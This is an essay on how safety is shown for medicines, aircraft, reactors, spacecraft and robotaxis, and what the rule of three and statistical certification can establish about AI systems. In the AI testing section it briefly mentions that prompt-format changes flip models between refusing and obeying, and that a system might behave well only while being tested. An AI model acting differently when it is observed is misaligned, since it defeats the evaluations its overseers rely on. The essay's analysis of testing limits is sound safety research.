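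Regulators do not require an explanation of how a drug works. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still do not fully understand how they cause unconsciousness. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. The FDA approved it for that purpose in 1970, and its mechanism remains uncertain. An effective dose of lithium is close to a poisonous one, and doctors learned from experience to manage that danger by measuring the level in patients' blood. Under Prasad and Makary's policy, a new drug whose mechanism is so poorly understood might need two trials.

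### TGN1412 and rofecoxib

Researchers had a much clearer idea of how TGN1412 worked. It was an antibody designed to activate T cells, a kind of white blood cell, and its developer hoped it would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. In March 2006, at a trial unit in London, six healthy men received one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours, all six were dangerously ill from a massive release of the immune system's signalling proteins, and several of their organs began to fail. They survived with intensive care, though one lost parts of his fingers and toes. Later research found that the monkeys' versions of some T cells involved in the human reaction lack the drug's target, so the monkeys' tolerance of a much higher dose was weak evidence that the drug would be safe for people.

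British regulators had authorised the trial, so their review did not prevent the harm, but the trial was only the first stage of testing and only six people had taken the drug. Staff began the infusions about ten minutes apart, too close together for the first man's reaction to serve as a warning. If they had waited a day between volunteers, they would probably have injured only one. Under European guidance, researchers should now leave time between dosing the first volunteers. When choosing a starting dose, they should also consider the lowest dose likely to have any effect, not just what animals can tolerate.

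The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in 1999 because it relieved arthritis and was expected to cause less stomach bleeding than older drugs. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, those taking rofecoxib had roughly four times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not test this explanation. A later trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in patients with a history of bowel polyps. Those on rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo. That is about one extra event for every 140 patients treated for a year. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

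By then tens of millions of people had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is uncertain, but even a small increase in the risk of a common disease harms many people when so many take the drug. Such an increase is also hard to notice. A doctor who sees several babies with the same rare malformation will suspect a common cause, but a heart attack in an elderly patient with arthritis seems unremarkable.

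Experts disagreed about rofecoxib even after the placebo trial. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Merck should be allowed to sell the drug again, though the company never did.

### What makes the practice defensible

Thalidomide, TGN1412 and rofecoxib all harmed people after meeting someone's standard of evidence. The case for using medicines without proof of safety must therefore depend on both the evidence and arrangements that limit the damage when the evidence is misleading.

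One of these is consent. The men who took TGN1412 had agreed to try a new drug, although nobody could tell them how dangerous it was. Patients who take an approved medicine usually bear its risks themselves and can expect some benefit. Thalidomide did its worst harm to children, who had no say. Doctors in loosely run trials also gave it to many American women who did not know it was experimental. The 1962 consent rule was meant to stop abuses like this.

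Staged exposure means a dangerous drug will usually harm a few volunteers before it can harm a population. It works only if researchers wait long enough at each stage for harm to appear, and stop when it does. It works much better for quick, unusual reactions than for harms that are slow or common even without the drug, which is why it stopped TGN1412 but not rofecoxib.

A regulator has to be independent enough to refuse a drug that its maker believes in. Kelsey had no stake in thalidomide's sales, whereas Merck had a strong commercial interest in the explanation that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA is only partly independent, because company fees pay for much of its drug review and its leaders are political appointees.

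Someone must also be able to withdraw the drug. Merck, the manufacturer of rofecoxib, withdrew it more than four years after the first clear warning. The FDA did not get a warning about heart risks onto the label until 2002, partly because it had to negotiate the wording with Merck. In 2007 Congress gave the agency the power to order label changes and further studies. A medicine is relatively easy to recall, since it does not copy itself and most drugs leave the body within days or weeks. But a recall cannot undo a heart attack or a malformation, so it protects a population only if the first harm is limited to a small part of that population.

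## On what grounds are aircraft, reactors and spacecraft operated?

Regulators approve aircraft and reactors once the makers or operators have argued convincingly that serious failures will be rare enough. A drug developer can give a medicine to 3,000 people and count the side effects, but an aircraft manufacturer can't measure a new airliner's crash rate by flying it until it crashes. Its engineers list the ways the aircraft could fail, estimate how likely each one is, and add protection until the estimates are low enough. When accidents expose mistakes in this reasoning, they revise it. Nuclear engineers and NASA have made similar estimates, with mixed results.

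### One in a billion

Regulators allow a failure to be more likely if it would do less harm. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator to airliner manufacturers, gives these limits:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
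| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The limit for catastrophic failures goes back to British work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. Officials took severe accidents to happen about once in a million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to do no worse than that. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways of failing catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

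1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The target therefore depends on a rough estimate and a convenient round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed to meet it and the FAA's other requirements have been acceptably safe in service.

No test programme could confirm that an aircraft design meets the target of one failure in a billion flight hours, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead argue that it does by calculating from the failure rates of components, which they can observe. In an example using the FAA's figures, a backup part has an undetected fault one-thousandth of the time, and the main part fails once in a million flight hours. If the two faults are independent, the aircraft loses both parts once in a billion hours. Data on components are rarely precise, so the FAA may accept a calculated failure rate up to three times the target.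 Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, doubts that anyone could set a similar target for AI alignment (whether an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend), because researchers have neither comparable failure records nor a well-defined list of ways to fail.

A low calculated probability of failure is not enough to get an aircraft approved. With few exceptions, designers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however reliable it seems, and show that the aircraft would survive. They must also look for events that could disable several parts at once, such as a fire, a fluid leak or a faulty sensor that feeds several systems. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, the FAA will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient. The FAA also does not think anyone can usefully calculate the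 probability of pilot error. It asks manufacturers to check that pilots will recognise a warning and have a reasonable chance of responding in time.

Much of the experience behind these rules comes from accident investigations. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the cabin burst from metal fatigue, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland had earlier tested a cabin section through more than 16,000 such cycles. But it had first exposed that section to unusually high pressure, which made the metal more resistant to fatigue, so the test gave little evidence of how long the cabins that passengers flew in would last.

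### Software without a failure rate

Engineers can count how often pumps wear out, but software doesn't wear out. A mistake in a program has the same effect whenever the same conditions arise, and the FAA accepts that a complex system may have too many possible states to test them all. It therefore relies on controlling how people write and check the software, with stricter controls where a failure would do more harm.

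The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011, which divides software into five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), developers of level A software must trace every system requirement through more detailed requirements to the source code and its tests, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that no requirement calls for counts against them even if it works. Someone other than the author must review the evidence.

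Level A also specifies how thoroughly to test each decision in the program. For example, if a program reverses the engines' thrust only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, testers must show that changing either condition alone changes the outcome. Passing such tests shows that developers looked carefully for mistakes, but not that the software will fail less than once in a billion hours.

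*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been due to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That is a very good record, but it covers only one kind of error, since software can meet all its requirements and still crash an aircraft if the requirements are wrong. The standard also suits programs that people write line by line. Zietsman notes that European aviation bodies have acknowledged its limits for neural networks, which acquire their behaviour in training, so developers cannot trace it to requirements in the usual way.

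### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On each flight, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic function called MCAS, working as Boeing had specified, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as a familiar kind of fault and correct it within seconds, so it classed the failure in normal flight as "major". The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic therefore did not apply, and Boeing did not have to do the most detailed analysis. It tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots on the two flights that crashed faced several alarms at once. Before the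 first crash, most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's agreement.

Independent scrutiny also failed. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch, and some of the responsible FAA officials did not know. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

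The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly, and the agency issued guidance in 2024 to carry out that instruction. Proving that the original program met its specification would not have prevented the crashes, because the error was in Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond.

### Two pumps and a shared cause

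Engineers often calculate the chance of an accident with a fault tree. They start with an unwanted event and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An "and" gate means that all the failures below it must happen, and an "or" gate means that any one is enough. An event tree starts with an initial fault and works forward to its possible consequences. Probabilistic risk assessment combines such trees with failure rates to estimate risk.

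Suppose that a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and that each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Cooling fails only if both pumps do, so an "and" gate joins them. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a loss of the electricity they share. An "or" gate must now join the shared cause to the pair of separate failures:

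(0.00095 × 0.00095) + 0.00005 ≈ 0.000051

The chance of losing cooling is now about one in 20,000, roughly fifty times higher. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so a third identical pump would hardly help if the same power cut stopped it too. Driving one pump with steam would be better.

Shared causes of failure can be hard to foresee. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled emergency cooling systems that were meant to back one another up. The operators prevented a meltdown by improvising with other pumps.

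### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975, a team led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen completed the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It was the first probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants, and some officials had been nervous about it. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser on reactor safety, who wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

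The team had to estimate the chance of a core meltdown, which had never happened in a commercial reactor. They broke the plant down into parts and combined the parts' failure rates. Where records were poor, they used figures from similar equipment and specialists' judgement, usually expressed as a range. They had little evidence about causes that could make several parts fail together. For some of these, they took the geometric mean of the chance of failure if the parts were entirely independent and the chance if they always failed together. For the two pumps above, this gives the square root of 0.000001 × 0.001, or about one in 32,000. No observation of pumps supports this figure, though it looks plausible. The study concluded that a reactor would melt down about once in 20,000 years of operation.

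In 1977 the Commission asked a group that included critics and defenders of WASH-1400 to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted the study's method. They saw nothing wrong with fault trees as such, because these are simply applied logic, and thought the Commission should use them more. WASH-1400 had shown which sequences of failures mattered most, including those involving small coolant leaks and human errors. It had also uncovered a valve problem, since dealt with, that was the largest contributor to the calculated risk of one type of reactor.

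The reviewers also defended expert judgement in principle, noting that betting odds on horse races are subjective probabilities, yet agree remarkably well with the results over the long run. But bettors have seen thousands of races finish, whereas the reactor specialists had never seen a commercial reactor melt down.

Lewis and colleagues rejected the claimed accuracy of the overall figures. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, because the errors ran in both directions. For example, the study had probably underestimated shared causes of failure, but it had also given operators no credit for improvising as they had at Browns Ferry. The reviewers were certain, however, that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Harold Lewis, who had led the review, agreed with an interviewer that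 the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

The reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. They found the calculations so hard to follow that other experts had difficulty checking them. They also objected that the summary, the part most people read, played down the consequences of an accident and the uncertainty of the figures. The summary had compared the risk of 100 reactors killing 1,000 people with the risk of a meteorite doing so.

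In January 1979 the NRC announced that it had withdrawn its endorsement of the summary and agreed that the original review had been inadequate. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the Commission as also saying that it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, defended the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that they probably overstated the risk, and that if they understated it, they did so by a factor of less than four.

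Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had stressed small leaks and human error among other dangers, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission was neglecting them. The study was more useful for describing how a meltdown might happen than for estimating how often one would.

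Later experience has not settled whether that estimate was right. American reactors have had one meltdown in more than 4,000 reactor-years, compared with about 0.2 expected from the study's figure, but a single meltdown is too little evidence to refute it. Worldwide, at least five power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years, but one of them, at Chernobyl, had a very different design. Another three were at Fukushima in Japan, where a single tsunami knocked out the power supplies in 2011, so treating those meltdowns as independent would repeat the mistake made with the pumps.

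### The Space Shuttle's two estimates

NASA's managers and engineers disagreed by a factor of about 1,000 over how likely a flight of the Space Shuttle was to end in disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman examined their estimates after the Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle at roughly 1 in 100, and managers as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

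NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. Each had a crew of seven. If the risk was the same on every flight, the estimates compare with the record like this:

| | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | About 1 in 1.1 million |
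| Engineers | About 1 in 100 | 1.35 | About 39% |
| What happened | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 | 2 | – |

Two losses are too few to give a precise rate, and NASA later estimated that the risk fell from about one in ten on the earliest flights to one in 90 on the last. But the record is consistent with the engineers' figure and almost impossible to reconcile with the managers'.

The managers could have consulted the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which Feynman reported had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, about one in 24. He thought special care might bring that below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. Success also reassured the managers too easily. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on several flights before Challenger. In one case it had eaten a third of the way into a seal, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. But the designers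 had not intended the seals to erode at all, so the damage showed that something was wrong. Challenger was lost when a seal failed on a cold morning. Similarly, pieces of insulating foam had hit the Shuttle on many flights before one fatally damaged Columbia's wing.

### Safety cases and Nimrod XV230

Safety cases spread from the British nuclear industry to others, often after a disaster. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore platforms write safety cases. The government made this compulsory in 1992 and extended the requirement to railways in 1994.

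A company can comply with a fixed list of rules without thinking about dangers the rules leave out. A safety case requires the company to explain why its system is acceptably safe. The drawback is that the company writes the argument and wants it to succeed.

In September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct, a danger that had been present in the Nimrod fleet for decades.

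BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 that should have identified the danger. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The safety case rated the relevant fire hazard as improbable, partly because of factual mistakes. The defence company QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, approved the work without checking it properly.

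Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" so that authors would look for danger first, but Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases. A new name would probably have made little difference at BAE Systems and QinetiQ, where the people responsible did not expect to find any danger.

### How close this comes to proof

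Some of this practice closely resembles proof. The figure of one in a million for two pumps follows deductively from their failure rates and the assumption that they fail independently. The FAA tells manufacturers to state and justify the assumptions behind such calculations and, if they can't check an important one, to add an extra margin or show that the conclusion would hold without it. When such an argument is explicit, a critic can find and challenge a premise that looks wrong. Lewis and colleagues struggled to do this with WASH-1400 because it was so hard to follow.

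A proof covers every case in its model, whereas a fault tree includes only the failures that someone thought of. Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible in principle for a fault tree to be complete in the mathematical sense. Analysts can at best give reasonable assurance that they have left out only small risks. A simple tree also treats a valve as either open or closed, though real valves sometimes leak, and it handles fires poorly because their effects depend on how far they spread. Even for the failures it includes, a fault tree gives only a probability, which may depend on someone's judgement.

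A formal proof can also depend on mistaken premises, which were the worst errors at Boeing and BAE Systems. Correcting them required reviewers with enough information to recognise a bad assumption and enough authority to reject it. Neither aircraft had such reviewers until people had died. Investigators could then use the wreckage and flight records to find out what had gone wrong, and the rest of the fleet could still be repaired or retired.

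## How much safety can testing establish?

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can usually rule out a failure rate above about 3/n. Testing can therefore show that failures are uncommon, but showing that they are extremely rare takes more tests than anyone can run. An aircraft manufacturer that relied on testing alone would need about 342,000 years of failure-free operation to show that a system meets the target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

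### The rule of three

Suppose that every test of a system has the same chance p of ending in failure, and that the result of one test does not affect the others. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they keep is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

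p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n. For example, if none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, the upper bound on the rate of liver failure is one patient in 1,000. A system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. Nor is the bound an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero.

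### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

For a system that runs continuously, engineers can count hours instead of tests. To bound the failure rate at one in a billion hours, they need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 342,000 years with one copy of the system or 342 years with a thousand copies.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A system that only just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but they thought the cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

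They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to find and fix bugs, then extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

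The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. But when researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. As with the two reactor pumps, the failures had a shared cause, in this case the way programmers think. Testing cannot rule out such failures either, because versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably run for a century without doing so.

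Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either lower the target or give up trying to confirm it by experiment. They made an exception for software that rarely has to act and is quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months instead of 1.14 million years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

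### What a clean record should make people believe

The rule of three ignores whatever engineers knew before the tests. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as a prior, which sets out how likely they thought each possible failure rate was. A uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes, it gives the chance that the next m tests will all succeed as

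(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, this probability is just over one half. A system that has passed 10,000 tests has about an even chance of passing all of the next 10,000, but only about a 1% chance of passing all of the next million.

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London derived the equivalent result for running time in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They admitted that their "ignorant" prior was unrealistic, since engineers usually have some reason to trust a program. They therefore asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to give a program an even chance of running for a million hours after seeing it run for 1,000. In one of their examples, the engineer must already put the chance at 46%, so the test raises it by only four percentage points. They concluded that anyone who believes after 1,000 hours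 of testing that a system will run for a million must have believed it before the test.

This conclusion depends on a prior that spreads belief smoothly over the possible failure rates. Suppose instead that an engineer sees a 10% chance that a program has no dangerous faults and a 90% chance that it fails about once every 100 hours. A program of the second kind would run for 1,000 hours without failing only about once in 22,000 attempts, so a clean test would raise the engineer's confidence that the program has no dangerous faults from 10% to more than 99.9%. The test is informative because the engineer has ruled out failure rates in between, such as once in 100,000 hours. A 1,000-hour test would almost certainly miss a fault that rare, so the engineer needs some other reason to rule it out.

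Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual reasons for confidence were strong enough. A developer's success with similar products adds only a little confidence. A long history of repairs doesn't guarantee improvement either, because in some large systems each new repair eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. A proof, or a design simple enough to check completely, could exclude rare faults as far as its assumptions hold. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of the debate 20 years on, Littlewood and Strigini describe such evidence as support for the probability that a program is perfect, rather than for a particular failure rate.

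By 2011, faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more testing. The main doubt was then whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results was correct. Littlewood and Strigini said they had never set a numerical limit on what engineers can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. But some requirements had become even harder to demonstrate. The Sizewell B reactor's protection system was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, while a newer British reactor design allowed at most one failure in a billion.

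The good safety record of aircraft software does not contradict any of this. Littlewood and Strigini thought engineers might achieve such reliability but be unable to know it until the software had been used a great deal. One way to avoid the problem is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from other protection.

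### The record of self-driving cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

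Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost that far. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At least one person has died in a crash involving its cars. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo may not have been to blame, but it counts crashes regardless of fault in its comparisons. With one death instead of none, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, and the upper bound is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, higher than the human rate. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

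Its safety claims rely on less severe crashes, which are common enough to count. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the figures are 55 and 95%. Working backwards from these gives the approximate totals:

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
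|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 1,025 | 185 |
| With serious or fatal injuries | 58 | 3 |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Waymo had three serious crashes, and even if that was lucky, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about eight, far below the 58 estimated for human drivers. Any serious error is more likely to be in the estimate for human drivers.

To make that estimate, Waymo takes police reports from the areas where it operates and adjusts them for location and type of road, leaving out motorways. It also adds injury crashes that people probably did not report, using a correction of 32%. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters. But Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the company's operating areas have almost no snow and that the comparison does not fully allow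 for differences such as the time of day. The cars also often drive between fares with no passengers who could be injured.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics consider the average human driver a poor standard. Waymo's cars are new and have expensive sensors, whereas many people drive old cars or drive distracted, so the gap in accidents may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car. It matters less to pedestrians, whose safety depends on the cars and drivers actually on the road.

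The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers. The institute also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure, although in Austin the robotaxis crashed 4% more often than people. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

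Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where they operate. The company could gather that evidence only by putting the cars on public roads. This was defensible partly because a crash harms only a few people, so Waymo or a regulator could have stopped the service before a bad design killed many.

### Ten thousand clean runs of an AI system

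Developers can test an AI system faster than they can test a car, but people may also use it far more often. Suppose a system completes 10,000 test runs without doing anything dangerous. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, it could still fail once in about 3,300 runs. If people use it 10 million times a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 dangerous failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million test runs without a dangerous failure, and to lower it to one a year, about 11 billion.

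These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use, their results are independent and the system stays the same. An error in any of these assumptions can matter more than the number of tests.

Suppose that 1% of real use is of a kind the tests left out. The tests then put no upper limit on the failure rate in those 100,000 runs a day, and the system might fail on all of them. Levy and Perl cite research in which even minor changes to a prompt's formatting made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests could fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because it can receive an effectively unlimited range of inputs. A random sample could measure the failure rate without covering every input, just as a pollster need not question every voter, but testers can't draw a random sample from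 future use. Some users will also search for inputs that make the system fail, and once they find one they can repeat it as often as they like. A system that can recognise a test might behave well only while it is being tested.

Tests are not independent if many of them are near copies of one another. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 rewordings of each of 100 tasks, and the system handles every rewording of a task the same way, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests. The bound rises to 3%, or 300,000 failures a day. Failures in use may also cluster, because copies of an AI system share its faults. An average of 3,000 failures a day could mean about a million on one day each year and none on the others, which might do much more damage than the same number spread evenly.

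A developer who updates a system has to judge how far the old test results apply to the new version, and the rule of three can't be used for that. Repairs after testing create a similar problem. If a developer finds five failures, trains the system to avoid them and then repeats the same 10,000 tests, a clean result may show only that the system has learned those tests, so the developer needs new ones.

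The bound also holds only if the people or programs marking the tests notice every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/n, or 6,000 failures a day.

### A proposal to certify AI systems statistically

In April 2026 Levy and Perl, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed that regulators certify AI systems using such tests. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require developers to control risk, but Levy and Perl point out that none sets a numerical limit or a method for checking it. In their scheme, a regulator would publish the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it covers. The developer would have to show that the system's failure rate, plus a margin for sampling error, is below the limit.

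Their method starts with an input that the system handles correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many slightly altered copies, by adding glare for example, and records how much confidence the system gives to the most plausible wrong answer for each copy. It then fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to these scores to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. Repeating this for many photographs gives an average failure rate, and a formula called Hoeffding's inequality gives its margin of error.

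Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measurements from such a system. They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance, without giving the answer. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it is

ln(100) / (2 × 0.000000001²) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18

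photographs. At a million a second, testing them would take about 73,000 years. If the system examines ten images a second and a single mistake counts as a failure, the limit per image must be 36,000 times lower still.

A developer who fits a bell curve to a thousand scores can calculate the chance of a far rarer event, but cannot check from those scores whether the curve is accurate that far out. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, and a sample of a thousand seldom reaches beyond four. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation. In one check on a language model, the method's estimate differed from the true value by 0.17 percentage points. That error is impressively small for ordinary purposes, but it is 1.7 million times larger than one in a billion.

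The scheme handles changes to the system well, because a developer would have to test again after any significant update. It also draws its altered copies at random, which avoids some of the trouble with near-identical tests, though Levy and Perl admit that sampling could miss a small but catastrophic weakness. The scheme reflects real use much less well. It starts from photographs that the system already classifies correctly, so it doesn't count pedestrians the system misses in ordinary conditions. The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks and any conditions outside the published range. Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that would make the vehicle fall back on a safe manoeuvre when it leaves that range, but safety would then also depend on the monitor.

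The method is harder to apply to language models. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the models' scores often did not follow a bell curve, so the method's formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest testing a related kind of change for which the curve does fit, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. If users are more likely to make typing errors, however, the resulting certificate would be valid but would not cover the more likely problem. Where no suitable range of changes exists, they recommend human supervision and provisional safeguards for now, although they cite research showing that people who supervise fast automated systems tend to trust them too readily.

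## What has formal proof achieved where it has been used?

Formal proof has removed nearly all programming errors from a few small pieces of software, including an operating-system kernel and the core of a compiler. The bugs researchers found in verified software were mostly in the specifications, the unproved code around the proved parts, and the tools that check proofs.

### Proving a small program correct

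Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer checking each step, that software or hardware meets its specification. For example, a program can return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, by returning a if a > b and b otherwise.

The programmer first specifies that the result must be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. She then models the program by giving "if", ">" and "return" exact mathematical meanings. Next she proves that the model meets the specification. If a > b, the program returns a, which satisfies all three conditions. Otherwise, it returns b, which also satisfies them because b is at least as large as a. Finally, she runs a proof checker, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic.

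The two cases cover every possible input. If a and b are 32-bit numbers, there are about 18 billion billion pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years.

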